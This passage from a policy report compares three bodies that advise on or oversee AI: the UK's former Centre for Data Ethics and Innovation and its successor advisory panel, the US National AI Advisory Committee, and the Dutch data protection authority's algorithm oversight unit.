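Replacing a board with a pool of experts also changes who sets the agenda. Officials choose which expert to call and what to ask, whereas a board that meets regularly and keeps minutes can raise questions that nobody in the department wants to hear. Former board members nonetheless spoke warmly of the centre's staff, and one said they had always taken the board's advice into account, so the trouble seems to have been more with ministers than with staff.

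### Renaming and break-up

In February 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name dropped "ethics" and presented technology adoption as the goal. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, Murray (2025) told parliament that the renaming had not changed the body's remit, although its functions had evolved since 2018.

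The unit kept its new name for less than a year. In January 2025 DSIT divided its work among three teams, as described in Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025):

- The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs shared digital services for government, took over the work on responsible AI in the public sector, including the transparency standard.
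- A new AI Opportunities Unit took over work with the wider economy, including AI assurance, meaning ways to test and check AI systems.
- The Digital Inclusion team took over research on public attitudes.

DSIT said this would put specialists closer to the teams introducing new technology. That is a reasonable argument for the transparency standard, since GDS has more contact with departments' digital projects than a small ethics unit would. It is less convincing for the first task ministers gave the centre in 2018, looking across the economy for gaps in regulation, which none of the three teams clearly inherited. The centre's remit may have survived the renaming intact, but no single body had it after January 2025.

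### The Responsible AI Advisory Panel

When DSIT broke up the unit, it promised a new group of outside advisers. The Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met on 2 March 2026, almost two and a half years after the old board closed.

The panel's terms of reference, which GDS (2025) published the previous July, make it a weaker body than ministers planned in 2018. They describe it as an "informal stakeholder group" whose advice does not bind the government. Members are unpaid, serve for one year at first and give the equivalent of one or two hours a month. They develop their own work programme, but must discuss it with the minister and a senior official.

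The panel does have a useful opportunity to examine individual government AI projects in detail, as long as they are not too highly classified. The minister can ask project teams to bring their problems to it. Such a review is not a standard step, so a team can go ahead without one if nobody refers it to the panel.

The members come from a wider range of backgrounds than the old board's. GDS lists a chair and 14 others, including people from the Trades Union Congress, the Local Government Association, Lloyds Banking Group and the parenting website Mumsnet. Lawrence, who chaired the old board when it closed, is also a member. The chair is Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, a data governance organisation.

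At the first meeting, the members mostly discussed priorities and ways of working (GDS, 2026). In June they turned to particular projects. Two subgroups had already worked with the team behind Gov Voice, which is exploring whether AI that speaks could help government call centres. Members stressed that the government should measure public trust and results for users as well as efficiency. They also discussed AI tutors for school pupils, including child safety and the need for strong evidence before wider use. They spent a good part of the meeting on the transparency standard (GDS, 2026).

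*Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes the panel as a pilot that "is not a governance body" and cannot give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. Its members do not have deep expertise in every relevant subject and cannot speak for everyone affected by public services. Stating these limits should make it harder for a department to present a conversation with the panel as official approval.

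Tennison also reported an early finding that public bodies struggle to test the answers AI chatbots give, partly because many lack collections of past questions with correct answers. A company might get away with a warning that its chatbot makes mistakes, but wrong advice from a public service can harm the people who follow it and damage trust in the service.

The panel's influence will be hard to judge from its meeting summaries, which list the topics and some general concerns but give few specific recommendations. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the advice on Gov Voice with what its developers later did. Tennison has promised an independent final report, which could provide that detail.

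The government around the panel has changed since June. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance. By September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, worked across the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the address on a letter to him from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

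The panel's terms still had it reporting to a DSIT minister. They also required it to meet at least quarterly, but GDS does not appear to have published a summary of a third meeting by early December 2026. The panel's first year ends in March 2027, when a minister is due to receive a recommendation on whether it should continue.

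## The US National AI Advisory Committee and the Dutch algorithm oversight unit

British ministers could close the centre's board because no statute protected it. The US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) has that protection because Congress ordered the government to create it. The Dutch government instead funded an AI oversight unit inside the data protection authority, an independent regulator. The US committee still exists in law but does not appear to have met since January 2025. The Dutch unit publishes regularly, though ministers have been slow to act on its warnings.

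### What Congress required

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of a defence law that took effect on 1 January 2021. The Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee and appoint its members. They advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office, a White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. The Act lists 13 subjects for advice, including US competitiveness and responsibility for AI systems that break the law. The committee must also have a subcommittee on law enforcement and report to the president and Congress at least every three years.

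The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 is meant to let the public know about, and take part in, meetings at which outside groups advise federal agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*. It also requires each committee to have a charter. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports NAIAC and pays its costs. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), the committee has 9 to 35 unpaid members, who generally serve three-year terms and meet at least twice a year. It costs about $750,000 a year, plus the equivalent of two full-time staff. Under FACA, a committee normally ends after two years unless the government renews it, but Congress exempted NAIAC.

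None of this guarantees that the committee does any work. The Act sets no minimum number of members or meetings. Under the charter, a federal official must call or approve every meeting and approve its agenda, and members serve at the Secretary's discretion. An administration that doesn't want the advice can leave seats empty and call no meetings, without asking Congress to abolish the committee.

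### Members and output

The Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee in April 2022. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists 12 who worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The others came mostly from universities and non-profit groups, with one from the union federation AFL-CIO. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, was chair, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair.

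By May 2024 the committee had held 26 public sessions, heard more than 70 experts and issued 18 recommendation papers, according to a NAIAC summary. Its first annual report, published in May 2023, contained 14 objectives and 24 proposed actions for the White House. Later papers were narrower, and two from February 2024 recommended that the government limit the exceptions that let agencies leave some AI tools, including sensitive law enforcement tools, out of their public inventories. These proposals placed duties on public agencies but few on the committee members' own employers.

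The committee then published less. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), which lists the committee's published work up to 21 January 2025, includes only one recommendation paper from after May 2024, on field tests of AI tools for police.

### Did the 2023 executive order follow its advice?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the committee's first annual report. According to NAIAC's summary, the order put many of the committee's recommendations into effect. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) sets recommendations beside passages of the order, and they do overlap, but most of the ideas had other sponsors. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

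| The committee's advice, 2023 | What the order did | Who had raised it before | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior AI official in each agency | Required a chief AI officer in each agency | Trump, whose 2020 order had agencies name officials to coordinate its AI principles | The White House budget office kept the officers in April 2025 |
| A council for all emerging technology | Created a White House council for AI only | The National Security Commission on AI, in 2021 | The council lost its legal basis |
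| A national research resource, giving researchers computing power and data | Started a pilot | A separate task force, which had designed it | The pilot continued |
| A trial of NIST's AI risk framework in at least three agencies | Told several agencies to use the framework | NIST, which had published it for voluntary use | The framework remained, but the order's instructions lapsed |
| A university for digital civil servants, and more support for existing technology teams | Sought faster hiring of AI specialists, with no university | The National Security Commission on AI, in 2021 | The government closed 18F, one of the teams the committee had named |
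| Easier immigration for AI specialists | Told the homeland security department to review its rules | The National Security Commission on AI, among others | Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visa petitions in September 2025 |

The research resource is the clearest case where another body deserves the credit. The order describes the pilot as consistent with the recommendations of the National AI Research Resource Task Force, which Congress had created in the same Act as NAIAC. NAIAC had only urged the government to carry out the task force's plan.

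The National Security Commission on AI, a temporary commission that reported in 2021, had already proposed several of the other ideas. Yll Bajraktari, one of NAIAC's first members, had been that commission's executive director. Advisers can reasonably repeat good proposals from an earlier body, and doing so may have helped keep them under consideration, but it means that NAIAC's list of successes overstates its own contribution.

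NAIAC's best claim to influence concerns the order's provision for agency AI officers. Its report was recent, and the order gave the new officers much the same mix of duties as the committee had proposed: promoting AI, managing its risks and coordinating its use. The committee had also wanted one "chief responsible AI officer" for the whole government, according to Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023), but the order did not create that post. A Senate bill introduced between the committee's report and the order also provided for agency chief AI officers and a council. The White House could have taken the idea from the committee, the bill or its own officials.

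The government therefore adopted a fairly large share of the first report's recommendations, but the evidence that it did so because of the report is weak. The chief AI officers and the research pilot, which each had supporters in both parties, lasted best.

### The vote of January 2025 and the silence after it

Eight days after the revocation, on 28 January 2025, the committee voted for a report recommending ten priorities to the new administration. They included AI literacy, help for workers displaced by AI, AI for small businesses, and more money and legal authority for NIST's AI Safety Institute. Vogel described the recommendations as the start of a dialogue with the administration, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*.

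NAIAC's members tried to make their draft report welcome by citing Trump's own AI orders from 2019 and 2020 and presenting their proposals as ways to strengthen US leadership. The draft also states incorrectly that Trump signed the National AI Initiative Act on 20 December 2019. He vetoed the defence bill that contained it, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto.

The committee suggested that the White House ask the public about its priorities for AI, and in February 2025 the White House requested comments on a planned AI Action Plan. But Trump had ordered that plan on 23 January, five days before the vote, so the committee probably had little to do with it. The administration departed from the committee's advice on the Safety Institute. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and slides by NIST (2026) list AI adoption, competition with China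 and secure deployment among the center's main concerns.

The public record shows no NAIAC meeting since that vote. NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated in July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings or members, though readers can request a membership list by email. The page still includes a call for nominations. It also states that members may be asked about topics in the AI Action Plan, so someone has revised the description of their work even though the committee seems idle.

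It is unclear whether anyone still holds a seat on the committee. The original members' three-year terms ended in 2025 unless the Secretary reappointed them, and the D.C. Bar's speaker biography, *Miriam Vogel*, describes Vogel as a former chair. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced four more members in September 2024. Their terms would ordinarily run until 2027, but the Secretary could have ended them early.

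The Act did protect the committee from formal abolition. In February 2025 the Commerce Department closed 14 advisory committees that it was free to close, and four more ended that September, but NAIAC remains on the department's list of active committees. Its charter runs until September 2028 and sets a minimum of two meetings a year. If the committee has not met, the government has ignored that minimum with no visible consequence.

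### Who advises the president on AI now

In March 2026 President Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with the investor David Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as co-chairs (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). The American Institute of Physics noted that only one member, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist. Most of the others were technology executives and investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House said it would appoint more.

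On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force. Its members include the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries and Sacks, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should be responsible for. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials.

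At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a risk study from the science council. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The task force also set up three committees. One will work on how AI developers should warn the government about breaches and other problems, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

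Unlike NAIAC's members, the task force's members run departments and can act on their own conclusions. The science council's members know the industry well, but several lead companies with a direct financial interest in how strictly the government controls AI models. NAIAC has the stronger legal position because it, unlike the other two bodies, is established by statute, but it currently has much less access to the president.

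### Why the Dutch authority got an algorithm unit

The Dutch unit grew out of a scandal in which the tax administration, over several years, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Software it used to select claims for checking treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the next coalition promised an algorithm watchdog.

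The Dutch government gave the job of overseeing algorithms to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The AP already supervised any algorithm that processes personal data, and it had investigated the tax administration and fined it €2.75 million in December 2021. In January 2023 the AP opened the Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight. Because the AP already existed, the unit could start without waiting for parliament to create a new regulator.

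The Dutch government set aside €1 million for the algorithm oversight unit in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. At ordinary salary and office costs, the larger sum would pay for perhaps 30 people. That is far more support than NAIAC had, but modest for a unit that monitors algorithms across the economy.

The unit's three main tasks are to look for risks that cut across sectors, advise on them, and help regulators work together, as the AP explained in *AI and algorithm risks on the rise amidst increased use*. Cooperation matters because one system can fall under several regulators. For instance, a bank's credit-scoring program may concern the financial supervisors as well as the AP, and they could give the bank conflicting instructions.

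### Coordination and enforcement

People easily confuse the unit's role with the powers of the AP, the authority it belongs to. Waag's *Rapportage AI en Algoritmes Nederland (RAN)*, a guide to the unit's reports for people who advise clients, stresses that the AP can investigate and punish the misuse of algorithms. The AP had those powers before the unit existed, and they come from data protection law. In 2024, for example, it used them to fine the US company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building an illegal database of faces for facial recognition.

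The coordinating role gives the unit no power to fine a company over an algorithm that uses no personal data, or to tell another regulator which cases to take. Ministers do not have to accept its policy advice. Its position inside the AP still helps, because staff can learn from the authority's investigations, and a company that ignores a warning about personal data knows that colleagues elsewhere in the authority could open a case.

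### The risk reports

The unit's most visible product is a report on AI and algorithm risks, published about twice a year since July 2023. The first, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), covered everything from a single fixed algorithm to neural networks. Like the German commission, the unit did not want a definition of AI to exclude simple software that can do serious harm. It kept this broad scope in the second edition, *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024).

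Later editions combine a general assessment with particular themes:

- In summer 2024 the unit examined threats to reliable information in a democracy, and the use of profiling to choose whom to check. The second theme recalls the benefits scandal. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) also discusses random samples, which let an agency compare the people its algorithm selects with people chosen by chance.
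- In July 2025 it turned to emotion recognition, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection authority inquiry into artificial intelligence and algorithms*.
- In early 2026 it covered recruitment. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes a sharp rise in the use of AI by both employers and applicants, from drafting job advertisements to video interviews with virtual recruiters.

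In a paper for the Dutch Senate, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) described its work as part of a cycle of democratic control. Parliament sets limits, agencies disclose the algorithms they use, and audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists investigate and report back. The cycle also depends on the public, and the AP's regular risk reports do little for people who don't know their rights. A survey for the AP found that nearly two in five people did not know they could ask for human intervention when a computer makes an important decision about them, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026).

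### From advice to result

In its second report, the unit called for a national master plan for AI that would combine human oversight, secure systems and strict rules to keep organisations in control of their algorithms. The Dutch government does not appear to have adopted one. In March 2026, after two changes of government, the AP was still urging ministers to hurry. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reported that the AP was concerned about slow progress on supervision, standards and the registration of algorithms. The AP also found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms, which could lead them to overlook duties under the EU AI Act.

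The AP had more success with its advice on who should enforce that Act. In 2024, it and the Dutch digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) advised the government to divide supervision among existing regulators, with the AP and RDI coordinating. The government published a draft law for consultation on 20 April 2026. The draft would have the AP supervise banned practices, transparency duties and most of the listed high-risk uses, according to Agent Liability's *Netherlands AI regulation* (2026), while about eight other regulators would cover their own sectors.

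The draft follows the two regulators' broad plan, which is better evidence of influence than anything in NAIAC's list. But regulators that already had the relevant staff were the obvious candidates, and the AI Act itself points to data protection authorities for some sensitive uses, such as policing. The AP was also recommending a larger role for itself. Ministers probably accepted the advice partly because it was cheaper than building a new authority.

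### The unit's role under the AI Act

The AP's role remains partly provisional. The draft law had not passed by June 2026, and until such a law takes effect, the AP has no clear national basis for imposing the AI Act's fines. The Act's bans already bind companies directly, and the AP can still use data protection law against systems that process personal data. Agent Liability describes the AP as the main AI Act supervisor, but Dutch legislation had not yet given it that role.

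Accounts also differ on who coordinates. A table by Glacis (2026), a company that sells compliance services, showed the AP and the RDI sharing the task in April, whereas Agent Liability assigns it to the RDI. If the final law gives the RDI the lead, the AP will gain enforcement powers over AI but lose part of the coordinating role for which the government created its unit.

The AP is preparing for both kinds of work. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA sets its course for 2026–2028 with three strategic priorities*, it plans to coordinate AI Act supervision with other regulators and municipalities. It also plans to train the centres that receive public complaints to recognise algorithmic risks. The training could give the unit earlier warning of a scandal like the childcare benefits scandal, in which parents complained for years before anyone examined how the tax administration had selected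 them.
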